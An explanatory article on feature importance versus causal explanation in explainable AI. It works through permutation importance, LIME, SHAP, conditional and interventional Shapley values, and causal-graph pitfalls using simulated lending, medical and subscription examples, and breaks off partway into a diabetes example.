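# Feature Importance and Causal Explanation in Explainable AI

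## What do feature importance and causal explanation each claim?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of computer science that tries to make the outputs of machine-learning models understandable to people. *The role of causality in explainable artificial intelligence* (Carloni, Berti and Colantonio, 2023) dates the term to 2004. The term became popular after the US defence research agency DARPA launched a programme under that name in 2016. An XAI method usually produces a list of the model's inputs, with a number for how much each one mattered.

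Suppose a bank uses a model to decide on loans. A feature is one input variable to the model, such as income, savings or age. The model output is what the model predicts or decides, in this case whether to approve the loan. The outcome is the real-world quantity that the bank trained the model to predict, in this case whether the borrower repays. Output and outcome can differ, as when the model approves a borrower who then defaults. Feature importance is a score for how much a feature contributes to the model's output or accuracy. A score for a single prediction is called an attribution. The best-known attributions are Shapley values, which average a feature's marginal contribution over all the orders in which features can be added.

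### Two why-questions

Someone who asks "why?" about a loan may want to know what made the model produce its output, or what makes some borrowers repay and others default. *FADO* (Flaxman, Carr and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these two questions for explanation methods in general. Most of the literature is about why the model made its prediction, while a scientist who studies nature or society usually wants to know which variables would change the outcome if somebody intervened on them.

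Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) write in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that XAI methods by default explain the model and not the world. Their example is LIME, a popular method that fits a simple approximation to the model around one prediction. Suppose LIME marks age as important in a loan decision. The score would be the same whether age affects creditworthiness, stands in for some other variable, or matters only because the bank's past records carry an old bias.

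Why a model made a prediction and why an outcome occurred in the world are both causal questions, which is part of the reason people confuse them. A model is a program whose inputs cause its output, so an importance score can correctly explain the model's prediction. Readers make a mistake when they take that score as an explanation of the outcome itself.

The standard teaching example is ice cream and drownings. The slides for Boston University's *Causal Inference I* (Gardos, 2026) fit a regression that predicts drownings from ice cream sales. The slope is positive (0.032, with a confidence interval from 0.022 to 0.042), and the diagnostics show no problems. If a lifeguard service used this regression to plan its shifts, someone might ask why it forecast so many drownings for Saturday. "Because ice cream sales are high" would be true, since the regression has no other input. But it would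 be false as an explanation of why people drown. Hot weather increases ice cream sales and also sends people swimming, so banning ice cream would not prevent any drownings. When the slides add temperature to the regression, the slope on ice cream falls to −0.007, close to its true value of zero. In a higher-stakes example from the slides, patients who visit a hospital are more likely to die within the year than patients who do not. An insurer could use that association to forecast deaths, but nobody should use it to decide whether to see a doctor.

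The word "importance" hides further differences. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, separate its meanings by asking what it would take for a feature *not* to matter:

- Functional: changing the feature, with the others held still, never changes the model's output.
- Statistical: the feature is independent of the outcome, either on its own (marginal) or once all the other features are known (conditional).
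- Predictive: the best achievable accuracy is the same without the feature.
- Causal: setting the feature to any value leaves the distribution of the outcome as it was.

In a model that also includes temperature, ice cream sales are important under some notions on this list but not others. They matter marginally because they correlate with drownings. They don't matter conditionally or predictively, because they add no information once temperature is known, and they don't matter causally. They matter slightly in the functional sense, because the fitted regression multiplies them by −0.007, so changing the sales figure changes the forecast. Raskutti and colleagues match each notion to a different scientific question rather than choosing one as correct. They argue that analysts should substitute one method for another, or rank methods, only when the methods target the same notion.

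*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that most attribution methods compute associations relative to a reference distribution, and that these associations become causal only under assumptions that are "rarely stated and even more rarely satisfied".

### A small causal model

Stating the question about the world exactly requires a notation that distinguishes "income affects savings" from "savings affect income." Correlation cannot do this because it is symmetric.

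A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. A structural causal model adds the equations. In the definition of Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, it has four parts: background variables that come from outside the model; the variables that the model accounts for; one function for each of those, which computes it from its direct causes and some background variables; and a probability distribution over the background variables. A model with a single arrow, from income to savings, is enough to show how this works. It follows a loan example in Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, who put the share of salary saved at 0.3:

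savings := 0.5 × income + other influences

The sign ":=" marks an assignment, meaning that the right-hand side produces the left-hand side. We could use algebra to rearrange the equation and solve for income, but the result would be wrong as a causal claim, because paying money into someone's account does not raise their salary.

Suppose half of all applicants earn $40,000 and half earn $80,000. At either income, other influences, such as an inheritance or a costly illness, are equally likely to raise or lower savings by $10,000. That gives four equally common kinds of applicant.

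| Income | Other influences | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | −$10,000 | $10,000 |
| $40,000 | +$10,000 | $30,000 |
| $80,000 | −$10,000 | $30,000 |
| $80,000 | +$10,000 | $50,000 |

If we *observe* that an applicant has $50,000 saved, we can be sure that she earns $80,000. Suppose instead that a benefactor *brings* every applicant's savings to $50,000. This is an intervention, written do(savings = $50,000). Karimi and colleagues describe the do-operator as replacing the variable's equation with a constant and removing the arrows that point into the variable. Savings no longer depend on income, but incomes don't change, so half of the applicants still earn $40,000. In symbols, P(income = $80,000 | savings = $50,000) is 1, while P(income = $80,000 | do(savings = $50,000)) is ½.

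By contrast, intervening on income with do(income = $80,000) also changes savings, to $30,000 or $50,000, because the equation for savings stays in place. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) makes the same distinction with a lawn sprinkler. How long the sprinkler runs is a clue to the season, but switching it on by hand does not change the season.

Two additions turn this into a lending problem. Let borrowers who earn $80,000 repay and borrowers who earn $40,000 default, whatever they have saved. And let the bank's model look only at savings, approving anyone with at least $40,000. Three more terms can now be given with examples:

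- A confounder is a common cause of two variables, which makes them correlate without either affecting the other, as income does here for savings and repayment.
- A mediator is a variable through which one variable affects another, as savings carry the effect of income to the bank's decision.
- A collider is a variable that two others cause and that links them once it is held fixed: among applicants with exactly $30,000 saved, every low earner had good luck and every high earner had bad luck, although luck and income are unrelated among applicants as a whole.

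Any sensible importance score for this bank's model assigns all the importance to savings and none to income, which correctly describes the model. For the question about the world, Flaxman and colleagues propose the feature intervention effect, which is the average outcome when someone sets the feature high minus the average outcome when someone sets it low. This measure reverses the ranking, though both calculations are correct. Savings get zero because half of the borrowers repay at either setting, while income gets the largest possible effect because everyone repays at $80,000 and nobody does at $40,000.

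Raising an applicant's income can also change the bank's *decision*, even though the model never uses income as an input, because it can increase the applicant's savings, which the model does use. Income can therefore have a score of zero and still affect the decision.

### Association, intervention, counterfactual

The computer scientist Judea Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts questions about data into three levels. Association covers what we can infer from seeing something, intervention covers what happens if we do something, and counterfactuals cover what would have happened in the same case if something had been different. We can answer all three kinds of question for the small lending model.

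| Level | Loan question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Association | How likely is an applicant with $50,000 saved to repay? | Certain |
| Intervention | How likely would an applicant be to repay if someone set all applicants' savings at $50,000? | One half |
| Counterfactual | The bank refused a woman who earns $40,000 and has $30,000 saved. Would it have approved her had she earned $80,000? | Yes |

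We compute the counterfactual in three steps. First, we work out the other influences on her savings from what we observe. Half of her income accounts for $20,000 of her savings, so the other influences must have added $10,000. Second, we change her income to $80,000. Third, we run the equation again with the $10,000 unchanged, which gives savings of $50,000, enough for approval.

A question about intervention gets a less specific answer for the same change. If someone raised every applicant's income to $80,000, the bank would approve half of them. A man who earns $40,000 and has only $10,000 saved would be rejected, because the higher income would have raised his savings only to $30,000. Even a perfect experiment on income would give only the overall approval rate. To tell whether a given person would be approved, we need the equation and that person's own background influences. Pearl illustrates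 this with drug trials, where we cannot rerun the trial on the patients who took the drug to see how they would have done without it.

Pearl argues that a model that can be used to answer counterfactual questions can also be used to answer questions about interventions and associations, but that the reverse does not hold. For instance, a shop cannot tell from its sales records what would happen if it doubled its price, because customers met earlier price rises under other market conditions. Bareinboim and colleagues later proved more generally that data from one level are almost always insufficient to answer questions at higher levels. If a bank fits a predictive model to past records, the model and any importance scores computed from it describe only associations in the world, unless someone adds causal assumptions.

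The word "counterfactual" can be confusing because it has two meanings here. Carloni and colleagues point out that a "counterfactual explanation" in XAI usually means the smallest change to the input that would flip a classifier's output. For the woman above, that would be $10,000 more in savings. Finding this change doesn't require a causal model of the world, and the explanation doesn't specify how her savings could rise or what else would change with them. Pearl's counterfactual is a stronger claim, about what would have happened to her.

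### Why explanation leads to causes

Philosophers have mostly wanted more from an explanation than a good correlation, though a correlation might be useful enough for a bank. David Lewis, in *Causal Explanation*, holds that to explain an event is to provide some information about its causal history. In his example, the causes of a car crash include an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver, a blind corner and an oncoming car. Each of these has causes of its own, going back to the driver's childhood and beyond. On this view, a person who cites the tyre and a person who cites the drink do not really disagree, because they pick out different parts of the same history, perhaps because one wants to know what to repair and the other wants to know who was at fault.

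Lewis's standard for what counts as explanatory information is low. Even a doctor who says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue" rules out the possibility that the opium is inert and someone is secretly giving the patients a real sedative. By that standard, an importance score may carry a little information about the world. If savings reliably predict repayment, some causal story probably connects them, though the score does not identify it.

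James Woodward's account of explanation is more demanding. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* describes it, C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change E or its probability. A causal explanation must then answer "what-if-things-had-been-different questions" by showing how the outcome would have changed if its causes had been different. A man who takes birth control pills does not become pregnant, but the pills do not explain this, because he would not have become pregnant without them either. Ice cream sales fail to explain drownings for the same reason. They do explain the forecast of drownings, since a different sales figure would have produced a different forecast. Whether something counts as an explanation on Woodward's account therefore depends on what is being explained, which has to be specified first.

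Not every explanation is obviously causal. A parent can't divide 23 strawberries evenly among three children because three does not divide 23. Euler showed that nobody could walk across each of the bridges of Königsberg exactly once because of how the bridges connect. Many philosophers count these as mathematical explanations of facts about the world. Lewis, however, denies that particular events have any non-causal explanation, and Michael Strevens argues that the mathematics in the Königsberg case only represents causal structure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Strevens's reply is harder to extend to the strawberries.

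Philosophers also disagree about whether explanations of computer programs are causal. Interventionists like Woodward count an explanation that relates inputs to outputs through a computation as causal if it correctly describes how the outputs vary when someone changes the inputs. Other philosophers classify such explanations as non-causal. For a lending model, the label matters less than whether the explanation meets the interventionists' condition, which anyone with access to the model can check by changing an input and running the model again.

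## Why do most explanation methods report feature importance?

Changing an input and running the model again takes little computation, and most importance methods do some version of this. The methods differ in which inputs they change, how far they change them, and how they turn the results into one number per feature. Permutation importance, gradient saliency, LIME and SHAP are four of the best known.

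### Four ways to compute a score

The statistician Leo Breiman introduced permutation importance in 2001 for random forests, which are models that combine many decision trees. The procedure first measures a trained model's error on cases with known outcomes. It then shuffles one feature across the cases, so that each case receives some other case's value at random while its other features stay as they were, and measures the error again. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, write the result as

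importance of feature j = Σ [L(y, f(x with feature j shuffled)) − L(y, f(x))]

Here f is the model, y is the true outcome, L is the penalty for a wrong prediction, and the sum runs over all cases.

Suppose a bank approves anyone with at least $40,000 in savings. Its only mistake is refusing applicants who earn $80,000, have saved $30,000, and would have repaid. They make up a quarter of all applicants, so the error rate is ¼. If we shuffle savings among the applicants, each has a one-in-four chance of approval regardless of income, and the error rate rises to ½. Savings therefore get an importance of ¼, the increase in the error rate, and income gets zero because the bank doesn't use it.

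Breiman shuffled the inputs to each tree separately. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) shuffles the inputs to the model as a whole, so the procedure works for any kind of model. *TRIP* (Foote and Krizanc, 2025) still counts permutation importance among the most popular methods.

Gradient saliency began with image classifiers. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) take the score that a neural network gives to a class such as "dog" and compute its derivative with respect to every pixel, or how fast the score would change if that pixel changed slightly. The size of the derivative is the pixel's importance, and the method displays these values as a map. A single backward pass through the network produces all the derivatives. In a 2013 contest for locating objects in photographs, using the maps gave an error rate of 46.4%, although the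 network had not been trained to locate objects. The winning system, which was trained on marked locations, had an error rate of 29.9%. The method needs a model whose output varies smoothly, so it would be useless for the bank's cut-off rule, whose slope is zero everywhere except at $40,000, where it is undefined.

LIME explains one prediction at a time. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the steps, which for a text classifier are as follows:

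1. Treat the document as a list of words, each either present or absent.
2. Make many variants of it by deleting words at random.
3. Run the model on each variant and record the output.
4. Give more weight to variants that resemble the original.
5. Fit a linear regression that predicts the output from the words present, using only a handful of words.

The regression coefficients are the explanation. For images, patches of similar pixels take the place of words. Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that labeled newsgroup posts as being about Christianity or atheism, and was right on 94% of new posts. The explanations showed that it relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The researchers could find this fault without a theory of why people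 write about atheism.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, which treats the features as players in a cooperative game and the model's output as their joint payout. It requires a value function v, where v(S) is what we take the model to output when we know only the features in the set S. The Shapley value of feature i is then

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

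The sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, where |S| is the number of features in S and d is the total number of features. The bracket is the change in output when feature i is added to S. The fraction in front is the share of all feature orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The scores for one case add up to the difference between the model's output for that case and its average output. With 20 features there are more than a million sets, so Lundberg and Lee also proposed Kernel SHAP, which samples some of the sets and fits a regression like LIME's, with weights that make the coefficients come out as Shapley values.

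| Method | What it does to the inputs | What it reports | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | Shuffles one feature across cases | Increase in error | Model outputs; cases with known outcomes |
| Gradient saliency | Changes each feature by a tiny amount | Slope of the output | The model's derivatives; one case |
| LIME | Removes random parts of one case | Coefficients of a local linear fit | Model outputs; one case; a way to divide it into parts; a measure of similarity |
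| SHAP | Fills in the features that are not in S | Average change in output | Model outputs; one case; a background sample of data |

No causal graph appears in the last column. A bank already has its model and its records, so it can compute any of these scores without deciding whether income affects savings or savings affect income.

### Why these methods spread

This is probably the main reason most methods report importance scores, but there are others. The methods are general. Ribeiro and colleagues wanted an explainer that treats the model as a black box, so that practitioners could compare very different models and explain ones not yet built. The methods are also fast. On a laptop, LIME explained a forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds, although a large image network took about ten minutes. Even Hooker and Mentch, who want people to stop using permutation methods, grant that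 they need little computation, are statistically stable, have no settings to tune and are easy to explain to people in applied fields.

Shapley values have a mathematical argument on their side as well. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, lists the four axioms that people usually impose to make the division of the payout fair:

- Efficiency: the players' shares add up to the total payout.
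- Dummy: a player who adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every group get the same share.
- Additivity: a player's share in two games combined is the sum of her shares in each.

Only the Shapley formula satisfies all four. Lundberg and Lee proved a similar result for explanations that, like LIME's, assign each feature a number and add the numbers up. A proof of uniqueness appeals to anyone who has to defend a score to a regulator or a customer. But the proof applies to games, and there are many ways to turn a model into a game. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found that these ways give very different scores for the same prediction, which they say makes the uniqueness result "meaningless". *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) advises against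 using such scores except in narrow settings where they have a clear interpretation.

Software also mattered. Rozenfeld, who works at the lender Capital One, attributes SHAP's rapid rise to its basis in game theory, the speed of Kernel SHAP, and a free, well-maintained software package with good graphics.

Causal methods had no ready-made package for people who wanted explanations, because causal inference and XAI developed separately. Carloni and colleagues searched four databases for peer-reviewed work on both and found 51 publications, many of which criticise XAI for its lack of causality. *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Chou, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) names LIME and Kernel SHAP as the most widely cited methods for explaining a model after training. It also reviews counterfactual explanations and concludes that these have no basis in a formal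 theory of causation either. Neither review proves that the separation of the fields made importance scores dominant. But the separation does mean that when demand for explanations grew, partly because of laws that may require reasons for automated decisions, the available tools were those that ran on a model and a dataset.

Attribution tools are readily available, but their results often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Some of the disagreement comes from the value function, which SHAP users often choose without knowing it.

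### What does a model output when a feature is missing?

A model with two inputs cannot run on one, so the value function has to fill in the features that are not in S. There are two main ways to do this:

- The *conditional* value function averages the model's output over cases that share the known values: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].
- The *interventional* value function sets the known features to their values and draws the others from the whole population, whatever the known values are: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]. Many papers call this the marginal value function.

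They agree when the features are independent. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives an example of how they differ when features are correlated. Let the model be f(x1, x2) = x1, which ignores x2. Both features are binary and always equal, and each is 1 with probability 1/2. We want to explain the output for the instance (1, 1).

| What we know | Conditional v | Interventional v |
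|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x1 = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 = 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

With two features, the scores average over only two orders. If x1 comes first, it raises the output from 0.5 to 1 and x2 adds nothing, under either value function. If x2 comes first, the result depends on the value function. Under the conditional value function, x2 being 1 implies that x1 is 1 too, so x2 raises the output to 1 and x1 adds nothing. Each feature scores 0.25. Under the interventional value function, setting x2 to 1 leaves x1 at 0 in half of the cases, so the output stays at 0.5 until x1 is also set to 1. The scores are 0.5 for x1 and 0 for x2.

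Janzing and colleagues argue that only the interventional scores show which features drive the model. The conditional value function treats x2 = 1 as an observation, which changes what we believe about x1. To learn how x2 affects the output, we have to intervene by setting x2 and leaving x1 alone.

Although an intervention would normally require a causal graph, they argue that this one requires only the fact that a program's inputs cause its output. They distinguish a person's true features from the numbers entered into the model. In the world, income may affect savings, or a third factor may affect both, but changing the income entry in the model does not change the savings entry. Every entry feeds into the output. Setting some entries therefore leaves the others with their ordinary distribution, so the expected output under do(X_S = x_S) is exactly the interventional value function.

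Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations. Because these are hard to estimate, they suggested treating the features as independent, which in practice gives the interventional value function. Janzing and colleagues concluded that this approximation was the right choice, and that researchers working on better estimates of the conditional version were making SHAP worse.

They also ran experiments on linear models, and the interventional scores came closer to the correct attributions. This is weak evidence because they took the correct attribution to be a feature's coefficient times its distance from the average, which for a linear model equals the interventional Shapley value by definition. The case for interventional scores therefore depends on the argument about the do-operator.

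Rozenfeld points out that with two features, the conditional scores equal the average of the scores we would get if x1 caused x2 and those we would get if x2 caused x1. The conditional method in effect treats any correlation as causation in both directions. Suppose a second bank has the same applicants as before but approves them on income alone. For someone who earns $80,000 and has $50,000 saved, the conditional scores are 0.25 for income and 0.25 for savings, because income can be inferred from savings that high. Yet this bank does not use savings in its decision, and savings have no effect on income in the loan example.

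Defenders of conditional scores reply that these scores measure something else worth knowing. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, describe it as the model's dependence on the information a feature carries. They trained a model to predict whether people had taken LSD, based on their use of ten other drugs, and then trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 possible subsets of the ten. The average gain in accuracy from adding a drug matched its conditional score in the original model. So conditional scores can indicate which features are informative about an outcome, which is a question about association in the world.

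Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between interventional and conditional scores should depend on the use, and they support each with an experiment. In the first, they fitted a model of loan defaults and set each applicant's highest-scoring features to their average values, one after another. The predicted risk fell much further when they chose the features by interventional scores than by conditional scores. In the second, they simulated patients' response to a cancer drug from 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a lasso, a kind of regression that tends to keep one of several correlated features and drop the rest. The conditional scores recovered more of the 40 genes.

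The loan experiment measures how the model responds when someone changes its inputs, so it favours interventional scores almost by design. The gene experiment is more interesting, but spreading credit over correlated genes helped there because the lasso may have kept the wrong one. A biologist choosing which genes to test next might want that. The score still isn't evidence that a particular gene matters, since a gene with no effect on the response also gets credit if it correlates with one that has an effect.

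### Impossible inputs

The main objection to interventional scores is that computing them can require running the model on inputs that never occur. In the small case, we had to run it on (0, 1), although x1 and x2 are always equal. Hooker and Mentch make the same objection to permutation importance. If a model uses both sex and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy values means running the model on data about pregnant men.

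This causes no problem for f(x1, x2) = x1, because we know the formula. But a learning algorithm trained only on (0, 0) and (1, 1) could fit the data perfectly with x1, with x2, or with the product x1 × x2. For the instance (1, 1), the interventional scores are 0.5 and 0 for the first model, 0 and 0.5 for the second, and 0.25 and 0.25 for the third. The conditional scores are 0.25 and 0.25 for all three. Most of the dispute is between people who care about the program, who say these three different programs should get different explanations, and people who care about decisions, who say no applicant could ever tell them apart.

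Frye and colleagues take the second view, and they showed that it matters in practice. They trained a neural network on US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new model made the same predictions as the old one for 98.5% of the people in the data, and the two models had similar conditional scores, but the new model's interventional score for sex was zero. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) describes an earlier and more extreme demonstration. On realistic inputs, the models relied only on a sensitive feature such as race, but they were altered on unrealistic inputs so that the feature got no credit.

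An auditor looking for discrimination therefore has reason to distrust a score of zero. But a conditional score above zero doesn't prove discrimination. Chen and colleagues fitted a linear model of mortality to health data on 25,535 people and left out body mass index. The index still received conditional credit because it correlates with waist size and other features that the model used. A conditional score for sex would likewise be above zero for almost any model whose inputs correlate with sex.

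Unrealistic inputs can distort scores even when nobody is trying to hide anything. Frye and colleagues generated data in which 1% of cases were outliers because their first five features broke the usual pattern, and trained a model that detected outliers perfectly. Those five features should have had the five highest scores. Interventional scores failed to rank them highest in a quarter of explanations when there was very little noise, and in two thirds when there was more. Conditional scores failed far less often. The interventional method had spliced ordinary cases together, creating artificial outliers that were then included in the averages.

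Hooker and Mentch found something similar with ten features whose true effects they had set. When they gave the first two a correlation of 0.9, random forests and neural networks ranked both above three other features with the same effect. Linear models kept the right order. This happens because a forest has no data where one correlated feature is high and the other low, so its predictions there rely on distant cases and vary widely when either feature changes. The scores correctly described how the forests respond to such inputs, but not the relationship that the forests had learned from the data.

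There are several replies to the objection:

- **It is a practical problem.** Rozenfeld holds that the interventional method is sound in theory and that the trouble comes from sparse data and from models that extrapolate badly, both of which analysts can partly fix.
- **Test for it.** Foote and Krizanc offer a statistical test that detects when extrapolation has made permutation scores unreliable.
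- **Retrain without the feature.** Hooker and Mentch recommend this, among other options, since it involves no strange inputs. But as *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* points out, comparing two models does not measure how much either one relies on the feature.
- **Intervene, but stay realistic.** Taufiq and colleagues, two of whom had written the original argument with Janzing, keep the intervention and average only over inputs that resemble real data.

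The last of these may well combine the advantages of both for features with moderate correlations, but it doesn't help in the small example. If we set x2 to 1 and exclude the impossible input (0, 1), only (1, 1) remains, so the output is 1 and both scores return to 0.25. When two features always vary together in the data, a method that never varies them separately can't show which one the model uses.

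Researchers still disagree about which version of Shapley values is the default. Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, report that the interventional version now dominates in recent work and in the most common software, and that the creators of SHAP adopted it because of its causal meaning. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard. Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, works on the conditional version but says that the two answer different questions and that neither is better in general. That seems right, but the conditional version is the wrong tool for explaining what made the model produce its output, because it can credit an input that the program never reads.

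### How far a score is causal about the model

Chou and colleagues write that methods like LIME and SHAP compute correlations. That is a fair description of what the methods show about the world, but they also give causal evidence about the model. LIME deletes words at random, so its regression is fitted to the results of a randomised experiment on the model, and a word that the model ignores will get a coefficient near zero. Permutation importance and interventional Shapley values also come from changing inputs and recording the model's output. If a feature's score on either measure is nonzero, and the calculation is exact, the model responds to that feature for at least some inputs.

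A feature's importance score doesn't necessarily show how changing that feature would affect the model's output. Suppose a lender's model adds one point for every $1,000 an applicant has saved and subtracts one point for every $1,000 of debt. If the average applicant has $30,000 saved, someone with exactly that amount gets a Shapley value of zero for savings, because the score measures her distance from the average. Another $10,000 in savings would still raise her result by ten points. Someone with less debt than average gets a positive Shapley value for debt, even though borrowing more would lower his result.

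In a linear model, we can usually work out the effect of changing a feature by dividing its score by the feature's distance from its average. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this kind of inference is not possible in general for models as flexible as neural networks. Their theorem covers SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a reference input to the actual one. Without further assumptions, no way of interpreting these scores is guaranteed to beat random guessing about whether the output rises or falls when a feature increases near the case in question. This is because the scores must add up to the difference between the model's output and an average or reference output, so they depend on how the model behaves far from the case. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials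 in which researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival, an inference that the theorem rules out.

They advise stating the question first, then running the model many times on inputs chosen to answer it. A plain gradient is also reliable, but only for very small changes to the input.

So an interventional score is causal in the sense that it correctly averages the model's responses to changes in its inputs. The average is over a particular background population and includes combinations of inputs that may never occur, and it does not give the effect of any one change. The score also covers only changes to the model's inputs, not changes in an applicant's life.

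## When does feature importance mislead about causes in the world?

When we change one of a model's inputs, its output may change just as the outcome would if someone changed the corresponding quantity in the world. But the output may also change when the real change would have no effect, or the opposite effect. Which of these happens depends mostly on the feature's position in the causal graph.

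### Five places in a causal graph

Suppose a model predicts whether a person has lung cancer. In an example from *A Unified View of Causal and Non-causal Feature Selection* (2018), smoking and genetics cause the cancer, the cancer causes coughing and fatigue, and an allergy also causes coughing. We can add two features: peer pressure, which affects cancer only by getting people to smoke, and stained fingers, which come from smoking.

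| Feature | Place in the graph | Predicts on its own? | Adds information if we know the other features? | Would changing it change the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | Direct cause | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stained fingers | Confounded: smoking causes both | Yes | No | No |
| Peer pressure | Cause that acts through a mediator, smoking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Coughing | Effect of the outcome | Yes | Yes | No |
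| Allergy | Other cause of a collider, coughing | No | Yes | No |

The allergy is the least obvious case. It is unrelated to cancer, so on its own it doesn't help predict cancer. But if a person coughs, learning that she has an allergy makes cancer less likely, because the allergy already explains the cough.

The Markov blanket of lung cancer consists of its direct causes (smoking and genetics), its direct effects (coughing and fatigue), and the other causes of those effects (the allergy). *Dynamic Feature Acquisition with Arbitrary Conditional Flows* (2020) proves that, if every link in the graph shows up in the data, a feature adds information about a variable, given all the other features, exactly when it belongs to that variable's Markov blanket. So the best possible predictor will use coughing and the allergy, even though neither affects cancer, and can ignore peer pressure, which affects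 cancer only indirectly. People who read importance scores as causal effects can therefore credit features that aren't causes and dismiss real causes that act through a mediator.

Stained fingers and peer pressure have the same answers in both prediction columns but opposite answers in the last column. The same is true of smoking and coughing. A score that reflects only how useful a feature is for prediction can't distinguish the two features in either pair.

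Whether a mediated cause scores zero also depends on the value function. If the model uses only smoking, the interventional Shapley value for peer pressure is zero, but the conditional value can be higher. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) gives an example in which X causes M, M causes Y, and ordinary SHAP gives X and M 0.25 each. However, conditional values would also give some credit to stained fingers, which are an effect of smoking, so they don't solve the problem.

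Medical researchers often face confounding. *Machine learning algorithms for predicting glycemic control and weight loss outcomes*, a study of people taking GLP-1 drugs, cautions that its most influential predictors may be markers of disease severity or treatment complexity rather than factors that affect how patients respond.

### A simulated subscription business

In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article in the SHAP software's documentation, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, including SHAP co-creator Scott Lundberg, simulate 10,000 customers who may or may not renew a subscription. Because they wrote the equations, they know the true effect of every feature. They train a model on eight features using XGBoost, a popular method that combines many small decision trees. The training data omits two variables, how much the customer needs the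 product and how many bugs the customer ran into.

SHAP ranks discounts, advertising and bug reports as the three most important features. For all three, the pattern in the scores is misleading about what action to take.

| Feature | Apparent effect on renewal | True effect | Reason for the error | What would fix it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Positive | Positive | No error | – |
| Advertising | Positive | None | Usage and recent upgrades increase both advertising and renewals | Adjusting for usage and upgrades |
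| Sales calls | Weakly positive | More strongly positive | Much of the effect goes to another feature, interactions with the customer | Leaving interactions out |
| Discount | Negative | Slightly positive | Salespeople give bigger discounts to customers who need the product less | An experiment |
| Bugs reported | Positive | None | Customers who need the product use it more and report more bugs | An experiment |

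As Dillon and colleagues point out, no chief of engineering would agree to add bugs to keep customers. The advertising error is more dangerous because it is plausible. A company could spend more on advertising for a long time before noticing that renewals had not increased.

The advertising error can be fixed with the data the company already has. Dillon and colleagues use a method called double machine learning, which has three steps:

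1. Train a model to predict advertising from the other features.
2. Train a second model to predict renewal from those same features.
3. Test whether the part of advertising that the first model missed predicts the part of renewal that the second model missed.

If advertising caused renewals, the two residuals should be related. The test shows no evidence that they are (p = 0.85), which is correct because advertising does not cause renewals in this example.

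When Dillon and colleagues apply the same method to discounts, it estimates a large negative effect, although the true effect is slightly positive. The method can adjust only for variables in the data, and nobody recorded how much each customer needed the product. The output doesn't show that this estimate is wrong and the advertising estimate is right. To tell them apart, an analyst has to know something about how salespeople choose discounts. The company could also give out some discounts at random, so that those discounts wouldn't depend on need.

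Sales calls need the opposite treatment from advertising. In the simulation's code, each extra call adds 0.005 to a renewal score directly, 0.015 by adding an interaction, and about 0.018 by making the customer need the product more. A model that holds interactions fixed misses the 0.015. When Dillon and colleagues trained a model on sales calls alone, its SHAP values came closer to the true effect. Using calls alone works here because nothing in the simulation influences who gets called.

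An analyst should adjust for a confounder but not for a mediator, and she may not know which one she has. Dillon and colleagues suggest that adjusting is generally safer when she is unsure, because failing to adjust for a confounder tends to create false effects, while adjusting for a mediator tends to hide or split real ones. But this advice doesn't hold for colliders, where adjusting creates the false effect.

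### Does a big breakfast protect against diabetes?

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give an example with only two features. A doctor measures a patient's blood glucose to test for diabetes, but the patient has ignored instructions and eaten breakfast. In their simulation, 15% of patients have diabetes, and

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise

Here diabetes is 1 for patients who have it and 0 for the rest. Breakfast and diabetes are unrelated, but both raise glucose, so glucose is a collider.

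Suppose the glucose reading is 135. We can calculate the probability of diabetes from Martin and Haufe's equation and the distributions they assume:

| What the doctor knows | Probability of diabetes |
|---|---|
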